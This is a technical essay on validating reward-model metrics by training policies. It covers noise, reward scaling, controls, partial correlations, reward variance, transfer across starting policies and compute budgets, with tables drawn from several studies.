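Even a perfect correction for noise may not give a developer the correlation they need. Developers have only the metric as measured, noise included, so correcting for the metric's reliability would exaggerate its practical value. Correcting for noise in the outcome makes sense for measuring how well the metric tracks the average policy that a reward model produces. But a developer who will train only one policy gets a single noisy result, so the uncorrected correlation is the better guide. Researchers should therefore report the uncorrected correlation as the main result and give the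 corrected value separately, with its interval and the number of repeats used to estimate reliability.

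## What must be held fixed, and does the result carry over?

Repeating training runs reduces random noise, but it doesn't correct for a training setup that systematically favours some reward models over others. Researchers need to keep everything except the reward model the same, and to look for factors that affect policy quality but that the metric doesn't capture. Even a well-controlled study covers only the setups it tested, so a developer with a different starting policy also needs to know whether the result carries over.

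### A comparison in which only the reward model differs

*EnGRICH* includes a comparison in which only the reward model differs between policy training runs. The team trained four reward models from the same base model, Gemma 3 12B, one with its own method and three with older methods. It then trained one policy with each frozen reward model, always starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and running GRPO for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 prompts.

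| How the team trained the reward model | Average on seven reward model benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting policy, no training) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Preference labels only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The differences between the four policies must come from the reward models or from random variation between runs. The results table doesn't report the spread across runs, so the small differences among the three older methods may be noise.

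Across the four reward models, the benchmark average has a correlation of 0.99 with the average of the three policy scores. Four models are far too few to interpret this correlation, and the EnGRICH model alone accounts for 73% of its numerator. The comparison is useful evidence that the new method trains a better reward model, but very weak evidence that the benchmarks predict policy quality.

The starting policy and prompts can favor some reward models even when every run uses the same ones. The policy may suit reward models of its own lineage, as in the RewardBench 2 experiment, and the prompts may be closer to the training data of some reward models than to that of others. Researchers can't remove these advantages, but they can find out how much they matter by repeating part of the study with a second policy and a second set of prompts.

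### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Two studies can use the same KL penalty on paper and different ones in practice, because reward models score on different scales. If one reward model's scores are c times as large as another's, the training objective is

c · r − β · log(π/π₀) = c · ( r − (β/c) · log(π/π₀) )

Multiplying the scores by c has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient β by c. At the optimum of the penalized objective, if one response scores Δ points higher than another, its odds relative to the other are e^(Δ/β) times what they were under the starting policy. With β = 0.5, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by 7.4. A reward model with the same preferences but a scale twice as large would turn that into a two-point lead, which multiplies the odds by 55. The second policy moves further from the starting policy, and a researcher could mistake the result for a difference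 in the quality of the reward models.

To prevent this, researchers can score a fixed set of responses to many prompts with every reward model, then rescale each model's scores to the same mean and standard deviation. Rescaling separately for each prompt would erase differences in how clearly the reward models separate responses to the same prompt, and these differences affect learning. Per-prompt rescaling is appropriate only when the training algorithm already does it, as standard GRPO does, because it is then part of the setup that developers use. Best-of-n needs no correction because it uses only the order of the scores, as does DPO when the reward model only labels pairs.

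### The same settings or the same tuning effort?

Using identical settings for every reward model can still be unfair, because a learning rate that works well for one may be too high for another and make its policy collapse. But if the researchers tune the settings separately for each reward model, the one that gets the most attempts has the best chance of a lucky result. Suppose the settings make no difference and each run has noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The best of three runs will then score about 0.5 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 0.9.

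Shared settings may still favor the reward model used to choose them. Xie and colleagues used the same settings for all five of their reward models, but first made development runs that varied the KL coefficient, the maximum response length, the checkpoint and the amount of data used to calibrate the judge. They don't state which reward models they used in these runs. If they tuned mainly with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which later produced the best policy, the settings may have suited it best.

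A reasonable compromise is to tune on one or two reward models outside the pool and use those settings for every model in it. The researchers can check this choice by retraining with three reward models from the pool, say those with high, middling and low metrics, at half and double the learning rate. If the resulting policies rank differently, the study's correlation depends on the settings, and the researchers should report that. The alternative is to try the same few settings with every reward model and choose the best for each on separate prompts. With three settings, a budget of 24 runs would cover only eight reward models.

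### Positive and negative controls

Controls are extra policies whose results the researchers can roughly predict. They show whether the experiment can detect a good reward model and whether something other than the reward model is raising the scores.

Comparing the trained policies with the starting policy shows whether training helped at all. In *EnGRICH*, the RM-NLHF policy scored higher on IFEval, a test of instruction following, than the policies from the two other older methods. But all three scored below the starting policy, so training with these reward models seems to have made instruction following slightly worse.

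A **random reward** assigns each response a random number. This number contains no information about quality, so any consistent change in the outcome comes from the training procedure. Several such runs also show how far policies drift apart by chance.

**A length-only reward** scores each response by its number of words. If a policy trained on it does well with the judge, the judge favours long answers, and the study's outcome partly measures length. The researchers should then correct for length or choose another judge before interpreting any correlation.

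**The gold reward.** Training on the gold reward, or on verified correctness, should produce a clear improvement. If it doesn't, the training may be too short or the KL penalty too strong, and finding no differences between the reward models would be weak evidence about the metric.

However, training on the gold reward does not necessarily produce the largest gain in gold reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policies trained with an imperfect reward model initially gained gold reward faster than a policy trained on the gold reward. The normalised drop ratio of Wen and colleagues, which divides by the gain from optimising the gold model, can therefore exceed 1 in a short experiment.

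One run of each control adds only three policies to the study, since the starting policy needs no training. Like anchors, the controls belong in the scatter plot but not in the main correlation.

### Adjusting for size, lineage and accuracy

When the researchers can't hold a property of the reward models fixed, they can try to remove its effect in the analysis. Larger reward models, for example, may have both higher metrics and better policies. The partial correlation between metric M and outcome O, adjusted for size S, is

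r(MO|S) = (r_MO − r_MS · r_OS) / √((1 − r_MS²)(1 − r_OS²))

Suppose the metric correlates at 0.7 with the outcome and 0.8 with reward model size, and size correlates at 0.7 with the outcome. The partial correlation between the metric and the outcome, controlling for size, is (0.7 − 0.56)/√(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.33. Among reward models of the same size, the metric would predict the outcome much less well than its correlation of 0.7 suggests.

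For a partial correlation with n reward models and k adjustment variables, the standard error on Fisher's scale is 1/√(n − 3 − k). With 20 reward models and one adjustment variable, a partial correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.68. Detecting a true partial correlation this size with 80% power would take about 72 reward models, compared with 14 for an unadjusted correlation of 0.7. Most of the increase comes from the correlation being smaller after adjustment, and only a little from the extra variable.

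Adjusting for lineage takes more data than adjusting for size because lineage is a category. Five lineages require four variables, and a reward model that is the only one of its lineage then contributes nothing to the estimate. A common rule of thumb in regression is ten observations per variable, so a pool of 20 reward models allows the metric and one adjustment variable.

Researchers should choose which variable to adjust for before they see the results. Five possible variables can be combined in 32 ways, including using none, and each combination gives a different correlation to report. For a new metric, plain accuracy is usually the best choice, because developers already have it and want to know whether the new metric adds anything. Consequences of training, such as the policy's final reward, are unsuitable. The metric may predict quality because it predicts them, so adjusting for them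 could remove a real effect.

### How low reward variance slows learning

An adjustment only works for causes that the researchers have measured. Reward variance is an important cause that accuracy does not measure. To measure it, a researcher samples several responses to each prompt from the starting policy, scores them with the reward model, calculates the variance for each prompt and averages over prompts.

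Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers the probability of the rest. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number (a logit) per response, that number changes at a rate of

π(y|x) · ( r(x, y) − average reward for prompt x )

if there is no KL penalty. Suppose that a policy gives two responses with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.6 and 0.4, so the better response's logit grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and the rate is 0.005. Both reward models are perfectly accurate, but the policy learns ten times as slowly from the second.

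Razin and colleagues proved a version of this for language models in general. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance under the starting policy. This applies to the gold reward as well as to the reward used for training. A variance 1,000 times lower raises the minimum training time by a factor of 10, and the real slowdown can be larger. In the example above, the variance falls by a factor of 100, so the minimum time rises by a factor of 4.6, but the actual time rises by a factor of 10.

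An accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. For the simple kind of policy, the team also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong but gives a very high score to one good response. In best-of-n, the size of the gaps doesn't matter, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This may be one reason accuracy often predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning.

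To test the theory, the team trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs from the starting policy, a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, and pairs from an existing dataset. A sixth reward model was a compressed version of the gold reward, which ranked all responses in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. The team put all scores on the same scale and ran RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO, three times with each reward model.

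| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. With only six reward models, the interval for 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98. Razin and colleagues built the compressed gold reward to be accurate but to train the policy slowly, which lowers the correlation for accuracy. They note that the relationship can differ in other pools of reward models.

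The compressed gold reward provides better evidence than the correlations. It ranks every response exactly as the gold reward does, yet the policy trained with it gained gold reward much more slowly than policies trained with the less accurate reward models. High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but its low accuracy kept it from producing the highest gold reward. The best reward model depended on the starting policy.

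The length of training also affects the result. Policies trained with the imperfect reward models reached their limit sooner, and their gold reward could then fall. A short study therefore favours reward models with high variance, while a longer one gives accuracy more time to affect the result. Measuring reward variance takes no policy training, so a validation study can report it for every reward model and starting policy. It is a strong candidate for the one adjustment variable.

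### An accurate judge with nearly constant rewards

Xie and colleagues saw low variance in practice when one of their largest reward models gave nearly constant scores. Their reward models were judges that checked each answer to a science question against a list of criteria. Some were probes, small classifiers that take a frozen language model's internal activations as input. Another was a generative judge, which writes out a verdict on each criterion. The table gives each judge's agreement with reference labels from GPT-4o (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) and its rewards late in training.

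| Judge | Agreement | Mean reward | Standard deviation within a group | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-billion-parameter probe | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| 8-billion-parameter probe | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| 8-billion-parameter generative judge | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, in groups of four in this experiment. In every group that the team examined, the larger probe gave all four responses more than 95% of the maximum score. Dividing by the standard deviation would magnify differences of 0.0005, but they might still be mostly noise. The generative judge agreed least with the reference labels, yet it separated the responses most clearly, and training with it produced a better policy than training with the larger probe.

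However, the team examined only eight groups per judge, all from the step 800 checkpoint, which it also used for the final comparison. The larger probe's policy had improved from 0.232 to 0.506 by then, so its rewards can't have been uninformative throughout. The policy may have found a kind of answer that always gets full marks. One of its responses repeated stray formatting markers and scored zero with the external evaluator, which suggests overoptimization. Measuring the spread at the start of training and at regular intervals would help distinguish this from a reward model that was flat from the beginning.

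The agreement scores also come from slightly different judges than the ones used in training. Xie and colleagues fitted the probe for the agreement test on 2,400 labelled responses and the probe for policy training on 500. A validation study should calculate the metric for the exact reward model that trains the policy.

### Thirteen reward models and four starting policies

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether results carry over from one policy to another. The team used 13 public reward models to train four starting policies: two Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. They trained each combination three times with RLOO, for a total of 156 runs, and measured the gain in gold reward using ArmoRM, a reward model outside the pool.

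The study also introduces harm-aware accuracy, a metric that depends on the policy. It relies on the fact that reinforcement learning generally doesn't raise the probability of a response whose reward is below the policy's average. Suppose the starting policy's average reward for a prompt is 2.0, and the reward model scores the better response 1.0 and the worse one 1.5. Plain accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the policy is unlikely to move towards either response. A weighted version counts examples more when the starting policy is likely to produce their responses.

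Some reward model errors can help policy training. In one of the team's small simulations, the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 5%, and a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. The rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is zero, so the mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, while the best response's logit grows at only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The policy soon settles on the mediocre response and stays there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward falls to −0.9 and only the best response gains probability.

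The table shows Spearman correlations between five metrics and the gain in gold reward, recalculated from the published scores, which are rounded.

| Metric | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training prompts | 0.13 | −0.12 | −0.21 | 0.34 |
| Weighted accuracy | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Harm-aware accuracy | 0.29 | 0.40 | −0.19 | 0.34 |
| Weighted harm-aware accuracy | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
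| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | −0.24 | −0.40 | −0.89 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicts training results better than plain accuracy for the two Llama policies and about equally well for the other two. None of the correlations is strong. With 13 reward models, a correlation near zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.55 to 0.55, and six of the 13 belong to the same Skywork family, so the effective sample is even smaller. For Qwen, seven of the reward models gave gains between 2.200 and 2.214, with standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.009 across runs, so their order is partly due to chance.

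The regret figures, given here as a percentage of the best available gain, look more decisive.

| Metric | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training prompts | 26% | 18% | 16% | 3% |
| Harm-aware accuracy | 0% | 0% | 22% | 3% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 28% | 24% | 25% | 6% |

The improvement for Llama 3B depends on a difference of two examples out of 500, though. Harm-aware accuracy is 93.0% for the best reward model and 92.6% for the one that plain accuracy selects. For OLMo, a difference of one example leads to a worse choice.

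Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with results for three of the four policies. For OLMo, the correlation's approximate interval is −0.97 to −0.61, so chance is an unlikely explanation within this pool. The team attributes the failure to the benchmark's prompts, which differ from the training prompts. Reward variance may also contribute. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy on RewardBench 2 but produced the second-best policy for both Llama 3B and OLMo. A reward model of the same name had the highest variance in the experiments of Razin and colleagues.

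A reward model can also work very badly for one policy and very well for another. On the training prompts, internlm2-1_8b-reward and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B differ in accuracy by one example out of 500. With Llama 1B, the Skywork model raised gold reward by 0.39, while the InternLM model lowered it by 1.95. A GPT judge preferred the InternLM-trained policy to the starting one only 0.9% of the time. With OLMo, the InternLM model produced the best of the 13 policies.

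Changing the gold model has an even larger effect than changing the policy. For Llama 1B, replacing ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B raised the correlation for plain accuracy from −0.12 to 0.76. Five of the 13 reward models in that version belong to the same family as the new gold model, and they had high accuracy and the five best outcomes. Without them, the correlation is 0.50, so shared lineage explains part of the increase. A study that used only the second gold model would have made accuracy look like a good metric.

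### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood pressure or tumour size used in place of outcomes that take longer to observe, such as survival. A surrogate can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments will help them. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of early death, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

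In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. The surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect, so that once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome. For reward models, this would mean that two models with the same metric value always produce equally good policies. Accuracy fails this condition for the InternLM and Skywork models, and for the two reward models in *R-Align* that had similar accuracy but opposite results.

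Few surrogates meet such a strict condition. In 2000 Marc Buyse and colleagues proposed measuring two kinds of association instead. The first is whether patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes. The second is whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. To judge a new treatment by its surrogate result, a doctor needs the second kind. The sample size for measuring that association is the number of trials, however many patients each one has.

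In a validation study, reward models correspond to treatments and training setups to clinical trials. A correlation within one setup shows that the metric agreed with the outcome there, but a developer with a new policy needs evidence that the metric predicts the outcome across setups. The parallel isn't exact, because doctors measure a surrogate again in every trial, while a reward model's benchmark accuracy is the same whichever policy it trains. Plain accuracy therefore can't predict that one reward model will work better for Llama and another for OLMo, though harm-aware accuracy and reward variance can in principle.

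### Predicting the ranking in a setup left out

The corresponding test for reward models leaves out one setup at a time:

1. Train policies with the same reward models in several setups that differ as developers' setups do, for example in starting policy, prompts or algorithm.
2. Set one setup aside. Use only the others to choose the metric and any weights, cut-offs or adjustments.
3. Rank the reward models for the remaining setup without looking at its policy results.
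4. Compare the prediction with the results, and record the rank correlation and the regret.
5. Repeat until each setup has been the one left out, and report every result as well as the average.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* provides enough data to try this with the four versions of accuracy on the training prompts. For each policy left out, the prediction uses the version with the highest average correlation on the other three. The last column uses no metric. It ranks the reward models by their average rank in the actual training results for the other three policies.

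| Policy left out | Version chosen on the other three | Correlation for that version | Correlation for earlier training results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Weighted harm-aware | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Llama 1B | Weighted harm-aware | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 1B | Harm-aware | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.7B | Weighted harm-aware | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The unweighted version does best on the other three policies, but it gives −0.19 on OLMo, where the weighted version gives 0.12. A researcher who picked the best version after seeing all four policies would miss this failure.

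Results from training other policies predict the order of the reward models better than any of the accuracy metrics do, which suggests that some reward models are better than others in several setups. However, these results don't reliably identify the best reward model. For Qwen, choosing by them gives RM-Gemma-2B, with a regret of 11%, compared with 3% when choosing by plain accuracy. They also barely predict the order for OLMo, where the correlation is 0.10, mostly because of the InternLM model. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.41.

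The difference in rankings between policies also limits how well a fixed metric can predict results for both. If the true rankings in two setups have a correlation of ρ, no single ranking can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. The rankings for OLMo and Qwen have a correlation of −0.23, so the limit is 0.62. Even a better benchmark can't exceed this limit unless its scores depend on the starting policy.

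Four policies are still a small sample of setups. If the tests were independent, a useless metric would correlate positively in all four about 6% of the time, and in five out of five about 3% of the time. The tests share the same reward models, so they aren't fully independent, and even five successes would be weaker evidence than five independent ones. To support a claim about new reward models as well as new setups, the researchers must also keep some reward models out of step 2 and predict their results in the setup left out.

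## What can a limited compute budget establish?

Testing a metric across reward models, seeds and training setups multiplies the number of runs. Twenty reward models in five setups require 100 policies, before any repeats. Few teams have enough compute to do this with large policies, so they have to decide which part of a claim to test and where an experiment that uses less compute can replace full training.

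### What scoring and training cost

Malik and colleagues list the compute behind RewardBench 2, mostly on Nvidia H100 GPUs.

| Task | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Scoring one 8-billion-parameter reward model on the benchmark | 0.13 (8 minutes) |
| Training one 8-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch | 64 |
| Training one 70-billion-parameter reward model | 1,280 |
| One PPO run (16 GPUs for two days) | 768 |
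| All 17 PPO runs | 13,056 |
| Whole project | 55,000 |

One PPO run uses as much compute as scoring almost 5,800 reward models. The PPO runs, the final scoring and one epoch of training for each of about 125 reward models add up to only 27,000 GPU-hours. Extra epochs, preliminary experiments and other work presumably account for the rest of the total.

EconoTimes (2026), in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, reports that customers paid $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, one of these PPO runs would cost about $2,100 and all 17 about $36,000.

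Other runs from 2025 and 2026 vary enormously in compute. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy 54 times for 200 steps each. This took 770 hours on A100s, an older type of GPU, or about 14 GPU-hours per run. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) used 750 A100-hours to train one agent that researches questions and writes reports, at a total cost of about $1,700. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, initial comparisons took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run, and the largest run took 100,000.

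A budget also needs a reserve. Wang and colleagues' published experiments used about 2,950 GPU-hours, but the whole project, including failed and discarded runs, used 3,450, or 17% more.

### Do rankings survive cheaper training?

**Smaller policies** save the most compute. The runs of Wang and colleagues took about one fiftieth as many GPU-hours as a RewardBench 2 PPO run, though they were also shorter. But rankings depend on the policy. They differed between OLMo and Qwen in the last section, even though both policies had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Results from a small policy therefore support claims about that policy, and a team needs separate evidence to extend them to a larger one.

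Adapters mainly save memory. The usual method, LoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. *SRPO* (2026) reports that an adapter reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on a mathematics test with about a third of the GPU memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites studies in which adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning. Adapters save much less computation. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), they needed 85% to 95% of the compute of full training to reach the same stage, with one seed per condition.

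None of these comparisons shows that adapters preserve the ranking of reward models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that full training changed the weights about seven times as much as LoRA did. A policy whose weights change less might also overoptimize less, which would favour reward models with exploitable errors. A team that uses adapters for every run keeps the comparison fair, but its conclusion then applies only to adapter training.

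**Shorter runs** can reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues edited a reward model to raise or lower the value it gave to headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of links. They measured the gap between the scores that the original reward model and a gold reward gave the resulting policies. When the six edits in the main analysis were ranked by the change in this gap, the rankings at steps 25 and 200 had a Spearman correlation of −0.77. The reversal also appeared with GRPO. Three replacements of the whole reward model kept their order, but three models would do so by chance one time in six.

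*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar reversal. A policy trained with a specially trained judge peaked at a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the judge had a lower peak but a rating of 542 at step 460.

Extrapolation could make short runs more useful. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits an S-shaped curve to early results:

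gain at compute C = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the pass rate that training approaches, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The team fitted such curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of 16,000-hour runs and used them to predict the second half. Some methods that led early had a lower A, so the fitted curve predicted later performance better than the early score did. But these runs rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. When A is above R₀, the curve can only rise, so it can't represent the decline in quality that an imperfect reward model may cause.

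A lower learning rate may also help. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared how small and large models ranked recipes for pretraining data. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they were trained at very low ones. This may not hold for reinforcement learning, but testing it on small policies would take little compute.

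### Combining a cheap outcome with an expensive one

A two-stage study measures one outcome for every reward model in the pool and a second, which takes more compute, for only a subset. Best-of-n is the obvious choice for the first outcome. At the speed of the RewardBench 2 evaluation, scoring 16 responses to each of 5,000 prompts would take about 1.4 GPU-hours per reward model. Scoring with a hundred reward models would take less than a fifth of the compute of one PPO run, excluding the compute to generate the responses, which is needed only once.

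The regression estimator uses the cheap results to correct for an unrepresentative subset:

z_combined = z(PPO, subset) + b · [ z(best-of-n, pool) − z(best-of-n, subset) ]

Each z is the Fisher-transformed correlation between the metric and the outcome in brackets. Suppose the metric correlates at 0.60 with PPO results in a subset of 20 models. It correlates with best-of-n results at 0.80 in the same subset but at 0.70 in the pool of 100. The metric happened to work unusually well on these 20 models, so the PPO correlation is probably too high as well. With b = 0.68, the combined value is 0.693 + 0.68 × (0.867 − 1.099) = 0.535, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.49.

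The best value of b is the correlation between the sampling errors of the two subset estimates. A researcher can approximate it by redrawing the reward models in the subset many times, calculating both z values each time, and correlating them. If the subset has m of the pool's N models, the standard error is

√[ (1 − (1 − m/N) · b²) / (m − 3) ]

The table shows how much this helps with 20 PPO runs and a pool of 100, assuming true correlations of 0.6 between the metric and PPO results and 0.7 between the metric and best-of-n results.

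| Correlation between best-of-n and PPO results | b | 20 PPO runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 21 runs |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 30 runs |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 42 runs |

The method helps only if the outcome that takes less compute correlates with the one that takes more, among the reward models that the claim covers. Across all 17 models in the RewardBench 2 experiment, best-of-16 and PPO results correlate at 0.85, which would make 20 PPO runs with the method about as informative as 35 without it. Without the worst model, the correlation falls to 0.18. Among the nine good models that match the policy, it is −0.11, although training noise could hide a real relationship. A team choosing among good reward models would have gained nothing from the method.

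When the low-compute outcome is uninformative, a well-chosen b is close to zero and does no harm. Fixing b at 1 is riskier, because the combined estimate is less precise than the PPO results alone whenever the errors correlate at less than 0.5. Estimating b from 20 models adds some uncertainty that the formula leaves out.

### Choosing the subset

The correction assumes that the subset is a random sample of the pool. A team may be tempted to train policies with the ten highest and ten lowest scorers instead, because they should differ most. This choice inflates the correlation. If metric scores are normally distributed, the top and bottom tenths together have 1.8 times the standard deviation of the whole pool. By the formula for restricted range, used here in the opposite direction, a true correlation of 0.5 becomes

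1.8 × 0.5 / √(1.8² × 0.5² + 1 − 0.5²) = 0.72

A study that uses only reward models from the two extremes of the metric would estimate the slope correctly if the metric and the outcome were linearly related. In the RewardBench 2 experiment the relationship levelled off, which such a study would have missed.

Stratified sampling covers the whole range without this inflation. The team sorts the 100 models by metric, divides them into five bands of 20, and draws four at random from each band. The subset then has about the same spread of metric values as the pool. If top models matter most, the team can draw more from the highest band, but it must then weight each model by the inverse of its chance of selection when estimating the correlation for the pool. It can also limit the draw to one model per lineage within each band.

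### Predicting a policy without training it

Hamidieh and colleagues developed PoEM to predict the policy that training on a new reward would produce. By the formula behind DPO, if a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the same weights combine the old policies:

π_new ∝ π₀ · (π₁/π₀)^α₁ · (π₂/π₀)^α₂ · …

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π₁, π₂ and so on are policies already trained on other rewards, and the α values are the weights. PoEM has four steps:

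1. Sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and score them with the new reward model.
2. Calculate log(π/π₀) for every response and every trained policy.
3. Subtract each prompt's average from the scores and the log-ratios, then regress the scores on the log-ratios to obtain the weights.
4. Generate new text by adding the weighted log-ratios to the starting policy's log-probabilities at every token.

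The team measured success by recovery, the share of the trained policy's reward gain that the prediction achieves. For learned reward models, recovery was 78% to 108% when the new reward was a mixture of rewards the old policies had been trained on.

Predicting a policy trained on an unfamiliar reward model is harder. The team trained policies on ten public reward models from different developers and predicted each policy from the other nine. Median recovery was 56%, compared with 44% for the single old policy with the largest weight and 60% for best-of-16. In the Skywork example described earlier, the combination from five related reward models recovered the full gain, but a combination from nine unrelated reward models recovered only 60%.

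PoEM can't yet replace training runs in a validation study. Recovery uses the new reward model's own scores, but a validation study needs true quality, and the two diverge under overoptimization. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that a prediction could fail if the sampled responses don't include a rare exploit, and they have not tested whether PoEM predicts unintended effects. The errors are also large compared with the differences between policies. In the RewardBench 2 experiment, the nine good PPO policies gained about 6 points over the starting policy and differed from each other by at most 1.2. Missing 44% of such a gain would mean an error of 2.6 points.

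The method is more useful for planning. Before generating any text, researchers can calculate coverage, the share of variation in the new reward model's scores that the regression explains on prompts left out of the fit. Across the ten public reward models, a version of this measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with recovery. High coverage means existing policies already resemble the one training would produce, so the next run should go to a reward model with low coverage. These experiments used adapters on a very small model, so a team with larger policies should first check a few predictions against real runs.

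Wang and colleagues make a simpler forecast, which needs no previously trained policies. For each of 200 prompts, they sample 16 responses from the current policy and calculate the covariance between the gold reward and the amount by which a planned edit to the reward model would change its scores. A positive covariance predicts that the edit will improve quality. Across six edits, the forecast had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the change in gold reward over steps 20 to 30, but by step 200 the ranking had reversed. For 13 edits from an earlier experiment, whose results the team already knew, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.51.

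Covariance is large when a reward model orders responses well and separates them clearly, so it combines accuracy and reward variance in one number and is worth testing as a metric. It could also serve as the low-compute outcome in a two-stage study, where a poor forecast would make the result somewhat less precise but not biased.

### Three plans

All three plans use public reward models. Training 20 new ones with 8 billion parameters each would add 1,280 GPU-hours per epoch. The intervals are for an observed correlation of 0.6 and assume independent reward models.

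| | 5,000 GPU-hours | 20,000 GPU-hours | 80,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at $2.74 per hour | $13,700 | $54,800 | $219,200 |
| Policy size (parameters) | 1 to 2 billion | 8 billion | about 8 billion |
| Reward models | 30 | 20 | 20, then 12 new ones |
| Setups | 2 | 1 | 4, then 1 new one |
| Repeat runs | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Total runs | 78, including 6 controls | 26 | 100 |
| Interval in one setup | 0.31 to 0.79 | 0.21 to 0.82 | 0.21 to 0.82 |

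A budget of **5,000 GPU-hours** covers six PPO runs with an 8-billion-parameter policy, and the interval for six models is −0.41 to 0.95. Small policies are a better use of this budget. At the rate of Wang and colleagues, 600 steps take about 43 GPU-hours, so allowing 60 per run leaves room for larger reward models. Training two policies of different lineages with each of 30 reward models takes 60 runs. Repeating six of the reward models once in each setup adds 12 runs, and three controls per setup add six. The 78 runs take 4,680 GPU-hours in total.

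At most, this plan can support the claim that the metric predicts training results for two small policies. It can also reject a metric with little compute, since we would need a good reason to expect a metric that fails for both small policies to work for a large one.

A budget of **20,000 GPU-hours** covers 26 PPO runs, each training an 8-billion-parameter policy. The runs use 20 reward models drawn from a larger pool by stratified sampling, and six of these models are used twice. The 26 runs take 19,968 GPU-hours, so the reserve for failed runs must be added to the budget. Three controls would add 2,304 GPU-hours.

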